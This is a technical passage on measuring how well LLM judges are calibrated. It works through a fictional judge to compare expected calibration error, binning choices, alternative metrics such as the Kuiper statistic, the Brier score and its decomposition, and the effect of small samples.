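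If an evaluator outputs only pass or fail and each verdict is treated as fully confident, its expected calibration error always equals 1 minus its accuracy. The gap in the pass bin is the share of passes that are wrong, and multiplying it by the bin's share of all N items gives the number of false passes divided by N. The fail bin likewise contributes the number of false fails divided by N, so the sum is the total number of errors divided by N.

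When bare verdicts are treated as having a confidence of 1, their ECE equals the error rate, so it adds nothing to accuracy. A judge that is right 97% of the time would get an ECE of 0.03 without stating any probabilities, which can mislead readers if a table lists it beside real calibration figures. Vote shares give nearly the same result when almost all the repeated runs agree.

### Choosing the bins

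The fictional judge returns only five values, so each can have its own bin. Token probabilities and probes may give almost every item a different value, so whoever computes the error has to decide how to group items into bins. Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length, while equal-count (or equal-mass) bins each hold the same number of items. Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. Radharapu and colleagues used ten for their judges.

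The choice affects the result even on the fictional judge's simple data:

| Bins for pass probabilities | ECE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 |
| 2 or 3 of equal width | 0.090 |
| 4 of equal width, each including its upper edge | 0.090 |
| 4 of equal width, each including its lower edge | 0.110 |
| 5, 10 or 15 of equal width | 0.110 |
| 5 of equal count | 0.080 or 0.100 |

With a single bin, ECE is the difference between the average pass probability, 0.62, and the base rate, 0.54. The low figures in the table all come from bins in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. With five equal-count bins, for instance, the ten items at 0.25 share a bin with the ten at 0.55. The probabilities in that bin imply eight passes and the labels contain eight, so its gap is zero, although the probability is off by 0.15 in each group of ten. The 40 items at 0.95 fill two more bins. The ECE is 0.100 if all six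 failing items among them land in the same bin, and 0.080 otherwise.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) lists this kind of cancellation as a fault of fixed bins, but it can also occur in equal-count bins. *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Sakai, 2024) gives an example where it lowers the ECE even though the system becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The system answers nine questions, and the lowest of three bins holds three answers with a confidence of 0.4, two of them right. Raising the confidence of the wrong answer to 0.6 lowers the ECE from 0.178 to 0.156, because the bin's mean confidence moves closer to its accuracy of 0.67. Sakai considers this a flaw. It arises because calibration is a property of groups, and it makes ECE a poor tool for scoring individual verdicts.

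The two rows for four bins differ only in which bin a value on an edge goes into. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge, which puts 0.25 in the same bin as 0.05, and 0.75 in the same bin as 0.55. Including the lower edge instead puts 0.75 with 0.95. Both are overestimates, so no errors cancel. This matters more for LLM judges than for most classifiers, because judges often give round numbers. All eleven possible vote shares over ten runs lie on the edges of ten equal-width bins. Guo and colleagues' convention also excludes a probability of exactly 0. This doesn't affect verdict confidence, which is never below 0.5, but code that applied the convention literally to the bare verdicts above would drop all 30 fails and return 0.20 instead of 0.24.

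Splitting bins on the same data cannot lower ECE, because it can only reveal gaps that cancelled out in the larger bins. But smaller bins also pick up more chance variation. Suppose the fictional judge's 100 probabilities differed slightly in the fourth decimal place and every item had its own bin. Each gap would then be the distance between the stated probability and the item's outcome, 0 or 1, and the ECE would be about 0.27. Most of that would be unrelated to calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated 0.75 is at least 0.25 away from any single outcome.

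In their simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that each sample size has a number of bins with the least bias, and that this number grows with the sample. They also found equal-count bins less biased than equal-width ones. Their own method uses equal-count bins and keeps adding more for as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. For a judge that returns only a handful of values, one bin per value is simpler and avoids cancellation between values, provided that each value has enough items. (How many is enough is a question about sampling error.)

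### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the numbers that go into ECE. The horizontal axis shows each bin's mean stated probability, the vertical axis shows its observed frequency, and a diagonal line marks perfect calibration. The fictional judge's pass probabilities give five points: (0.05, 0.00), (0.25, 0.40), (0.55, 0.40), (0.75, 0.60) and (0.95, 0.85). ECE is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of items in each bin.

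A point below the diagonal means that fewer items passed than predicted. Four of the judge's five points are below it, which fits its leniency. Whether such a point shows overconfidence depends on which side of 0.5 the predicted probability is. At 0.95 the judge was overconfident that items would pass, while at 0.05 it was underconfident that they would fail. At 0.25, where the point is above the diagonal, it was overconfident that they would fail. In a diagram of verdict confidence, every point below the diagonal shows overconfidence, so the axis labels are the first thing to check. Such a diagram also has no points below 0.5 for a binary judge, so at most five of ten bins are in use. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the other bins stay empty.

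The diagram can also show problems that the ECE of 0.110 does not. The fictional judge's line is flat between 0.25 and 0.55 because 40% of the items at each value passed according to the human labels. In this sample, items the judge narrowly passed at 0.55 therefore had the same human pass rate as items it failed at 0.25.

Guo and colleagues warn that the standard diagram does not show how many items each bin holds. The fictional judge's point at 0.55 stands for 10 items and its point at 0.95 for 40, but the two look equally important. Radharapu and colleagues print the share of the data on each bar to solve this. Lane adds error bars and recommends placing each point at the bin's mean probability instead of its midpoint. Midpoints would also distort the ECE. With five equal-width bins, the fictional judge's 0.95 would become 0.90, its 0.05 would become 0.10, and the ECE would drop to 0.080.

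### Adaptive, maximum, Kuiper and TH-Score metrics

Several other metrics keep the basic comparison but change one part of the procedure. The table applies four of them to the fictional judge, using pass probabilities for the first three and verdict confidence for the last:

| Metric | Difference from ECE | Fictional judge |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive calibration error | equal-count bins | 0.080 or 0.100 |
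| Maximum calibration error | largest gap instead of the average | 0.15 |
| Kuiper statistic | running total instead of bins | 0.085 to 0.120 |
| TH-Score | confident regions only; higher is better | 0.295 |

Nixon and colleagues introduced the adaptive calibration error (ACE), which also averages over the classes. A binary judge's two class probabilities sum to one, so both classes have the same error and ACE reduces to ECE with equal-count bins. Tian and colleagues computed ECE and ACE for their 14 judges, and with stated confidence the two never differed by more than 0.013, probably because most of the judges were overconfident at almost every confidence level. If a judge is overconfident at every level, its gaps between confidence and accuracy can't cancel within a bin, and ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy whichever bins are used.

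The maximum calibration error (MCE) is meant for uses where the worst case matters most. However, it gives a bin with one item as much weight as a bin with a thousand, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes it as very sensitive to small bins. If a judge gave a single wrong verdict at 0.35 confidence, below its usual range, that item's bin would have a gap of 0.35 but add only 0.0035 to the ECE of a set of 100. In Tian and colleagues' table, Qwen3-235B has the lowest ECE, 0.118, but an MCE of 0.635. Seven of the 14 MCEs are whole percentages, such as 40.00 and 80.00, which a bin with one or two items at a round stated confidence would produce, so each of those figures may reflect only one or two verdicts.

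The Kuiper statistic avoids bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, sort the items by stated probability and keep a running total of outcome minus probability, divided by N:

C_k = (1/N) × Σ (outcome − probability), summed over the first k items

The statistic is the highest value of this total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of 0. It equals the largest total discrepancy, in either direction, over any unbroken stretch of the scale. At the ends of the fictional judge's five groups, the total is −0.010, 0.005, −0.010, −0.040 and −0.080, so the range is 0.005 + 0.080 = 0.085. This discrepancy occurs over the stretch from 0.55 to 0.95, where the labels contain 8.5 fewer passes than the probabilities imply.

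Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object to ECE because the choice of bins is arbitrary and lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or not. Even with 32,768 simulated items, they found that ECE varied widely with the number of bins. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) also prefers the Kuiper statistic, partly for this reason. Fudging Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' own metrics is "simply impossible", as they claim, only when all the probabilities are different. They break ties at random, and the fictional judge has 40 items tied at 0.95. Its Kuiper statistic can be anywhere from 0.085 to 0.120, depending on the order of items within its five tied groups. Reading the running total only at the end of each group gives a single value.

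The choice between ECE and Kuiper can also change which method scores better. Radharapu and colleagues use a Kuiper statistic that weights each item's discrepancy by its stated confidence, because confident verdicts matter most to them. For the judge GPT-OSS-20B on JudgeBench, their probe beat the majority vote on this statistic, 0.060 to 0.074, but lost on ECE, 0.126 to 0.100. The Kuiper statistic uses a running total of discrepancies, which stays small when overconfidence and underconfidence alternate along the scale, while ECE counts both. The weighting further reduces the effect of low-confidence items. Both results are valid, but a team that cares about calibration across the whole scale should give more weight to ECE here.

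Tian and colleagues designed TH-Score for teams that accept confident verdicts automatically and discard or review the uncertain ones. It looks only at verdicts with a confidence near the top or bottom of the scale, within 0.1 of either end in their main experiments:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × share of items in the regions

The fictional judge has 60 verdicts with a confidence above 0.9, and 90% of them are right, so its score is (e^0.4 − 1) × 0.60 = 0.295. The score is useful for checking whether a judge has many confident verdicts and gets them right, but it is a weak measure of calibration because the stated probability only decides whether a verdict counts. If the judge had stated 0.99 instead of 0.95 for the same 60 verdicts, it would be more overconfident but have the same TH-Score. The formula even penalizes good calibration at the bottom of the scale, because verdicts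 correctly given a confidence of 0.05 are usually wrong, and low accuracy reduces the score. The result also depends on the cut-off. With a region of 0.05, which Tian and colleagues also tried, the fictional judge would score zero, because 0.95 is on the boundary and none of its verdicts is inside.

### A constant confidence can have an ECE of zero

Lane lists the well-known objection that a model can get a perfect ECE without looking at any of the items if it gives each one the base rate as its probability, like the earlier judge that returned 0.54 for everything. The same problem is easier to miss with verdict confidence, because the judge may have evaluated the items to reach its verdicts. Suppose the fictional judge kept its 100 verdicts but stated a confidence of 0.76 for each. Since 76 are right, the ECE of its verdict confidence would fall from 0.090 to zero. But the constant confidence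 would give no information about which verdicts to doubt, as the original confidence did (an AUROC of 0.75), so a team that picked the version with the lower ECE would pick the less useful one.

Switching to pass probabilities catches this particular case. A confidence of 0.76 means a pass probability of 0.76 for the 70 passes and 0.24 for the 30 fails. The expected numbers of true passes are therefore 53.2 and 7.2, but the labels contain 50 and 4, so the ECE is 0.064. However, a pass probability of 0.54 for every item would still give an ECE of zero. ACE, MCE and the Kuiper statistic would also be zero, at least when tied items stay together. TH-Score does not reward the constant 0.76, because none of the verdicts would be in its confident regions.

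The objection is right about the arithmetic, but it does not show that ECE is a bad measure of calibration. Verdicts that are right 76% of the time should have an average confidence of 0.76, and a team that only wants to estimate the judge's overall error rate could use the constant. The objection does show that ECE alone is not enough for choosing a judge. That choice also requires a measure of separation, such as AUROC, or a measure that rewards both calibration and separation, such as the Brier score.

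The constant confidence of 0.76 gets an ECE of zero here because it was set to match the accuracy on these same 100 labels. On a harder set, the same constant would be overconfident. Computing ECE on items that weren't used to set the probabilities, and separately for easy and hard categories, makes such a constant easier to spot.

ECE can also hide large relative errors on rare outcomes. Lane notes that ECE depends on the scale of the probabilities, so a model that assigns a probability of 0.001 to events with a frequency of 0.01 has an ECE of only 0.009, despite being wrong by a factor of ten. A judge that looks for rare safety violations could badly underestimate their probability and still appear almost perfectly calibrated.

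### What a report must state

To reproduce an ECE, readers need to know whether it was computed from pass probabilities or verdict confidence, and how those values were obtained. They also need the number and type of bins, the rule for values on a bin edge, and the treatment of ties and invalid answers. The sample size and accuracy should appear beside the ECE because readers can't interpret it without them.

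Authors also need to state the formula, because they use the same name for different calculations. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues weight each bin by its width instead of its number of items, which would give the fictional judge 0.120 with five equal-width bins. In their experiments, Roelofs and colleagues square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which would give 0.116. Even naming a published metric may not identify the calculation, so linking to the code is safer. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that a widely used implementation of a related metric, static calibration error, computes something different from the definition in the paper that introduced it.

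In their study of claim verification, do Rosario and Atef follow much of this practice. They state where each probability comes from, fix the model and data versions, and report ECE with a second set of bins as a check, because the result can change with the number of bins. They also do not put confidences that a model stated in words in the same table as probabilities that a decision model returned directly, because they argue that the two estimate different things.

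The most useful thing to publish is the data behind the figure. If a judge gives only a few distinct probabilities, a short table can list the number of items and the number of true passes at each one. The fictional judge's table has five rows, which are enough for a reader to compute any version of its ECE. A judge whose probabilities are all different needs a file with one line per item, giving the pass probability, the verdict and the reference label.

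## Computing and interpreting the Brier score

The Brier score compares each stated probability with its own outcome, so unlike ECE it needs no bins. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)², summed over all N items

where p_i is the pass probability of item i, and y_i is 1 if its reference label is a pass and 0 if it is a fail. Lower is better. A judge that always returns 0.5 scores 0.25. One that is always certain scores 0 if it is always right and 1 if it is always wrong.

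For the fictional judge, the calculation looks like this:

| Pass probability | Passing items | Squared error of each | Failing items | Squared error of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.9025 | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.5625 | 6 | 0.0625 | 2.625 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 0.2025 | 6 | 0.3025 | 2.625 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 0.0625 | 8 | 0.5625 | 5.250 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 0.0025 | 6 | 0.9025 | 5.500 |
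| All | 54 | | 46 | | 16.050 |

The Brier score is 16.05 / 100 = 0.1605, with a standard error of about 0.026. The six failing items that the judge put at 0.95 contribute a third of the total. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so one failing item at 0.95 adds as much to the total as 361 passing items at the same value.

Using verdict confidence instead of pass probability does not change the Brier score. For a fail verdict, the switch subtracts both the probability and the outcome from 1, so the difference between them changes sign but its square stays the same. The fictional judge scores 0.1605 either way, although its two ECEs differ.

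The scale needs checking because Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both classes, which doubles the score for a binary judge. Lane notes that this version runs from 0 to 2, while modern usage keeps the score between 0 and 1. On the original scale, the fictional judge would score 0.321.

### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose that a share q of the items that look just like this one to the judge deserve a pass. If the judge states p, its squared error is (1 − p)² when the item passes and p² when it fails, so the expected score is

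q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. Any other value of p raises the expected score by (p − q)². A measure with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. If q = 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, stating 0.9 gives 0.17, and stating 1 gives 0.20.

Mean absolute error looks similar to the Brier score but is not proper. If the true probability q is 0.8, the expected error from reporting p is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 1. Selecting judges by absolute error would therefore reward overconfidence. ECE is not proper either. It is better for the judge that returns 0.54 for everything than for the fictional judge, even though the constant judge's Brier score is much worse (0.2484 compared with 0.1605).

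The penalty (p − q)² is small for small errors and ignores their direction. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, discusses an event with a true probability of 0.1. A forecast of 0 has an expected score of 0.10 and a forecast of 0.25 has an expected score of 0.1125, so the score favours the forecast that rules the event out. If the event is a safety violation, a team might well prefer the judge that overestimates its probability.

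### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score of 0.1605 doesn't show whether the judge is poorly calibrated or has trouble telling good items from bad ones. Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the score separates the two.

Group the items by stated probability. Let w_k be group k's share of all items, p_k its stated probability, q_k its observed pass rate, and ȳ the base rate. The algebra for a single item also works for a group, so the mean squared error in group k is (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k). Averaging over the groups gives

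Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² + Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k)

The second sum is the average variance of the labels within groups. The variance of all the labels, ȳ(1 − ȳ), equals this within-group variance plus the variance between the groups' pass rates, Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)². Substituting for the second sum gives three terms:

Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

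Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' pass rates differ from the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the labels, so no judge can change it. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, credits Frederick Sanders (1963) with the two-part version. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, call the two parts calibration loss and refinement loss. The term "sharpness" is best avoided because Lane uses it for resolution and Hebling Vieira uses it for the within-group variance.

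Here are the fictional judge's terms:

| Pass probability | Share of items | Observed pass rate | Added to reliability | Added to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00050 | 0.05832 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00225 | 0.00196 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00225 | 0.00196 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00450 | 0.00072 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.00400 | 0.03844 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.0135 | 0.1014 |

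Uncertainty is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484, and 0.0135 − 0.1014 + 0.2484 = 0.1605, as before.

More than half of the resolution comes from the 20 items at 0.05, all of which failed. The 40 items in the three middle groups contribute less than 5% of it, because their pass rates of 0.40 and 0.60 are close to the base rate. The judge's forecasts of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.75 therefore add little information beyond the base rate.

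Reliability uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them, so its values are much smaller. For the same groups, reliability is at least the square of the ECE, and the two are equal when all the gaps are the same size. The fictional judge's ECE is 0.110, and the square of that, 0.0121, is close to its reliability of 0.0135. An ECE of 0.05 with fairly even gaps would add only about 0.0025 to the Brier score.

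### When the three terms leave a remainder

The decomposition is exact if every group contains a single stated probability, as in the table above. With wider bins the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the full equation then has two more terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − 2C

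V is the average variance of the stated probabilities within bins, and C is the average covariance between probabilities and outcomes within bins. If an analyst put the fictional judge's items into two bins, below and above 0.5, reliability would be 0.0104 and resolution 0.0709. The three terms would then combine to give 0.188, which is 17% too high. Adding V (0.0175) and subtracting 2C (0.0450) brings the total back to 0.1605. The three-term total is too high because the judge also ranks items within each bin (a pass is more likely at 0.95 than at 0.55), and the two-bin resolution does not measure that.

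Stephenson and colleagues found the same effect in 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the sum of the three terms was up to 25% higher. They suggest adding the remainder to resolution, which makes that term less sensitive to the choice of bins. For the fictional judge, the adjusted resolution with two bins is 0.0983, close to the exact value of 0.1014.

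Groups can also be too small. Lane points out that if every item gets a different probability, resolution equals uncertainty and reliability equals the whole Brier score. The equation still holds, but it provides no information about the judge. Anyone using token probabilities or a probe therefore has to choose bins for the decomposition, though not for the score itself. The terms are also estimates from a limited sample, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) derives approximate formulas for their sampling variances.

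An alternative that needs no bins is Hebling Vieira's version of a decomposition from 1982. It has three terms, none of which can be negative:

Brier score = (s_p − s_y)² + 2(s_p s_y − cov) + (mean p − mean y)²

Here s_p and s_y are the standard deviations of the probabilities and the outcomes, and cov is their covariance. For the fictional judge, the three terms are 0.0205, 0.1336 and 0.0064. The third is the squared difference between the judge's average pass probability, 0.62, and the base rate, 0.54. The middle term is large because the correlation between probabilities and outcomes is only 0.62. No term isolates calibration. Unless a perfectly calibrated judge is always certain and right, its probabilities vary less than the outcomes do, which makes the first term positive.

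### The base rate and the skill score

A raw Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. A judge that always returns the base rate ȳ has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, ȳ(1 − ȳ). That is 0.2484 for the running example, but 0.09 at a base rate of 90% or 10%.

Suppose that a team accepts only judges with a Brier score below 0.2. This cut-off is demanding when the base rate is 54%, because a judge has to improve on a constant forecast of 0.54 by about a fifth to qualify. It is useless when the base rate is 90%, because a judge that returns 0.57 for every item qualifies with a score of 0.199, even though it doesn't distinguish between items and badly underestimates the pass rate.

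The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the judge with the constant:

skill score = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

The skill score is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that does no better than the base rate, and negative for one that does worse. The second form follows from the decomposition and expresses resolution and reliability as fractions of uncertainty. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes this as common practice. The fictional judge's skill score is 1 − 0.1605 / 0.2484 = 0.354. Its resolution is 41% of the uncertainty, and miscalibration lowers its skill by about 5 points. It would need a Brier score of 0.058 to reach the same skill at a base rate of 90%.

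The Brier score is the same for pass probabilities and verdict confidence, but the skill score differs. For verdict confidence, the outcome is whether the verdict was right, so the benchmark is a constant confidence of 0.76, the judge's accuracy. That constant has a Brier score of 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824, which lowers the skill score to 0.12. The skill score for pass probabilities measures how much better the judge does than someone who knows only the base rate. The skill score for verdict confidence measures how much the judge's confidence adds for someone who already has its verdicts and knows their overall accuracy.

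The skill score adjusts for the base rate but not for the difficulty of the items. In two of Hoessly's simulations, the expected base rate was 50%. In one, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median Brier score of 0.179. In the other, the true probabilities were mostly closer to 0.5, and predictions that matched them exactly had a median of 0.200. The skill scores are therefore about 0.28 for the predictions with errors and 0.20 for the exact ones. Hoessly concludes that Brier scores from different data sets are a poor basis for comparing models, so candidate judges should all be run on the same items.

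*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that rare outcomes have little effect on the Brier score, which can lead to a preference for naive systems. When the earlier model assigns a probability of 0.001 to events with a frequency of 0.01, the error adds only 0.00008 to its score.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive here. It is the average of −log(probability given to what happened) and is also strictly proper. With natural logarithms, the model's expected score is 0.070, compared with 0.056 for the correct probability of 0.01, so the mistake makes the score 25% worse. But the logarithmic score is infinite if a model gives a probability of 0 to something that happens. Lane warns that this sensitivity can cause major problems when some labels are wrong, as a few human labels usually are. Any one item can add at most 1/N to the Brier score.

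### Recalibration can halve ECE and barely change the Brier score

The two measures moved by very different amounts in a chemistry study, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that checks the claims in a language model's answer against chemical databases and physical laws. Its trust score is the share of checked claims that pass. Although this score is not an LLM judge's probability, they use it like one, to predict whether the claim the model committed to is correct.

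The raw trust score was overconfident, so it was corrected with Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve to convert scores into probabilities. On 484 held-out items, ECE fell 46%, from 0.111 to 0.060, while the Brier score fell only 8%, from 0.121 to 0.111.

Both follow from the decomposition. Platt scaling gives each distinct trust score its own new probability, so the items stay in the same groups. Each group keeps its pass rate, so resolution and uncertainty don't change, and the whole 0.010 drop in the Brier score must come from reliability. The squared ECE fell by about 0.009, from 0.0123 to 0.0036, which is consistent with this.

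Further calibration could improve the Brier score only slightly. With 81% of the claims correct, uncertainty was about 0.154, so the rescaling raised the skill score from about 0.21 to 0.28. If the remaining gaps are of similar size, even a perfect correction would lower the Brier score only to about 0.107. Most answers contained few checkable claims, so the trust score could take only a few values. More checks might help it separate right claims from wrong ones, which rescaling cannot do.

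*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves in general that recalibration can improve only the reliability term. It also gives an example of why resolution can be worth pursuing. Half of the items have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and the other half have a 10% chance, but the model returns 0.5 for everything. The model is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that returned 0.9 and 0.1 for the two kinds of item would score 0.09, so the other 0.16 comes from ignoring the difference between them. Murphy's three terms can't separate these two parts of the score, because they use only the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

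For the fictional judge, replacing each stated probability with the observed pass rate of its group would cut ECE from 0.110 to 0 but the Brier score only from 0.1605 to 0.147. The improvement would be smaller on new items, because these pass rates come from the same 100 labels as the scores. The ten items at 0.55 would also move to 0.40 and become fails, which would raise accuracy from 0.76 to 0.78.

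### Similar ECEs can hide a twofold difference in resolution

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three confidence signals in small Qwen2.5 models answering factual and mathematical questions. The signals were confidence stated in words, such as "fairly confident", which they converted to probabilities; agreement among ten sampled answers; and a probe on the model's hidden states. On all the available test questions, the ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement and 0.037 for the probe, and the difference between the best and the worst was well within sampling error.

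Those figures came from different sets of questions for each signal. For a fairer comparison, Ghosh and colleagues used the 842 questions that had all three. The model was right on 28% of these, so uncertainty was 0.202, from which the skill scores below follow:

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.171 | 0.15 |
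| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| Agreement of ten answers | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.147 | 0.28 |

Agreement had twice the ECE of stated confidence and also twice the resolution. Its reliability term was 0.006 worse than that of stated confidence, but its resolution was 0.032 higher, which gave it the best Brier score. (The terms combine to within about 0.001 of the Brier scores, rather than matching them exactly, because Ghosh and colleagues used ten bins.) Someone choosing by ECE would have picked stated confidence, the least informative of the three. However, agreement takes about ten times as much compute.

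Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the base rate. After Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated it, stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. This is similar to the judge that returns 0.54 for everything, though less extreme. Some of the resolution that stated confidence still had may come from differences in difficulty between the tasks, since a signal that returned only each task's average accuracy would have some resolution when the tasks are pooled.

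These models were answering questions rather than judging, so the signals may rank differently for LLM judges. But earlier comparisons that favoured a judge's stated confidence over its vote shares across repeated runs relied largely on ECE, so a team choosing between the two should also compare their Brier scores. Vote shares may do less well for a judge whose repeated runs nearly always return the same verdict.

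### The objection that the Brier score mixes two properties

The standard objection is that the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate items, so it cannot show that a judge is well calibrated. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* concludes that the score is suitable only for relative assessments of calibration. Hoessly lists "a low Brier score indicates good calibration" as a common misconception.

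The earlier judge that returned 0.6 for every passing item and 0.4 for every failing one has a Brier score of 0.16, almost the same as the fictional judge's 0.1605. But all of its verdicts are right, its ECE is 0.40, and its resolution is 0.2484, the highest possible on these labels. Its entire score comes from miscalibration, which a simple correction could remove, whereas the fictional judge would still score 0.147 after perfect recalibration.

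Defenders of the score reply that its decomposition measures separation and calibration individually. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that strictly proper scores in general can be decomposed this way, including those for more than two classes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) adds that having both properties on one scale is an advantage. Many practitioners report AUROC and ECE side by side, but these have no common unit, so if one judge has the better AUROC and another the better ECE, the figures do not show which difference matters more. The Brier score allows that comparison, and the paper gives an example in which a model with slightly worse separation gets the better Brier score because its calibration is much better.

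The reply works only if the terms are published with the score, because readers cannot distinguish the two judges at 0.16 from the total alone. The common scale also gives a loss of 0.01 in reliability the same weight as a loss of 0.01 in resolution, which suits some teams better than others. A team with enough labels to recalibrate a judge can remove most of the judge's reliability term, so it should choose mainly by resolution, while a team that has to use the probabilities without recalibration should choose by the Brier score.

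## How small samples distort calibration measurements

A measured ECE reflects both the judge's real miscalibration and chance variation in which items ended up in the validation set. With thousands of labels, this variation has little effect. The fictional judge's ECE of 0.110 was computed from groups of only 10, 20 and 40 items, and a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE about half that large on the same number of labels.

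### Why a calibrated judge has a positive ECE

If 0.75 is exactly right for the 20 items with that score, each has a 75% chance of deserving a pass. The expected number of passes is 15, but only 20% of such samples would contain exactly 15. The average distance from 15 is about 1.5 passes, which is a gap of 0.076 between the observed pass rate and 0.75. Surpluses and shortfalls balance out over many samples, but ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so they cannot cancel. Chance therefore raises the expected ECE in every group, and even a perfectly calibrated judge has an expected ECE above zero.

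Binning causes an error in the other direction, because overestimates and underestimates within one bin cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that an estimate of ECE has to account for both errors. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that binning can only understate a model's true calibration error. In their example with 25,000 images, an image classifier's error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

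On small samples, the upward error usually dominates. *V-ECE* tested estimators on 176 binary classifiers constructed so that their true calibration error was known. Some estimators of absolute error, like ordinary ECE, are fitted to the test labels themselves, and most of these overestimated the true error in 69% to 98% of the trials. Even the smallest test sets had over 900 items, far more than most validation sets for judges.

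### Calculating the noise floor

The noise floor is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated judge would be expected to show on a finite sample. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper on fitting scientific simulators, derives it bin by bin. If a bin holds n_b items with probability p_b and the judge is calibrated, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution. The observed pass rate then has a standard error of √(p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b). For a normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or 0.798, times the standard deviation. Weighting each bin by its share of the items gives

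noise floor ≈ Σ (n_b / N) × 0.798 × √(p_b(1 − p_b) / n_b)

For the fictional judge:

| Pass probability | Items | Standard error | Average gap by chance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.137 | 0.109 | 0.011 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 0.157 | 0.126 | 0.013 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0.097 | 0.077 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| Total | 100 | | | 0.058 |

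The measured ECE of 0.110 is therefore about twice the noise floor. For verdict confidence, which has only three groups, the measured ECE of 0.090 is also about twice the floor of 0.045.

A shortcut works when the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every bin holds the same number of items. The average of √(p(1 − p)) over that range is π/8, or 0.393, and 0.798 × 0.393 = 0.313. With B bins of N/B items each, the formula becomes

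noise floor ≈ 0.313 × √(B / N)

| Items | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.038 |

Sampling noise alone can give a perfectly calibrated evaluator an ECE of 0.10 on 100 items in ten evenly filled bins, so that result is not evidence of miscalibration. A team needs four times as many labels to halve the ECE expected from noise.

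Only bins that contain items count towards B, so for verdict confidence a standard set of ten bins counts as five at most. The shortcut also overestimates the floor for judges that give mostly extreme probabilities, because outcomes vary less at those probabilities. It gives 0.070 for five bins and 100 items, but the fictional judge's floor is 0.058 because 60 of its items are at 0.05 or 0.95. The full formula with the judge's own bin counts is therefore better.

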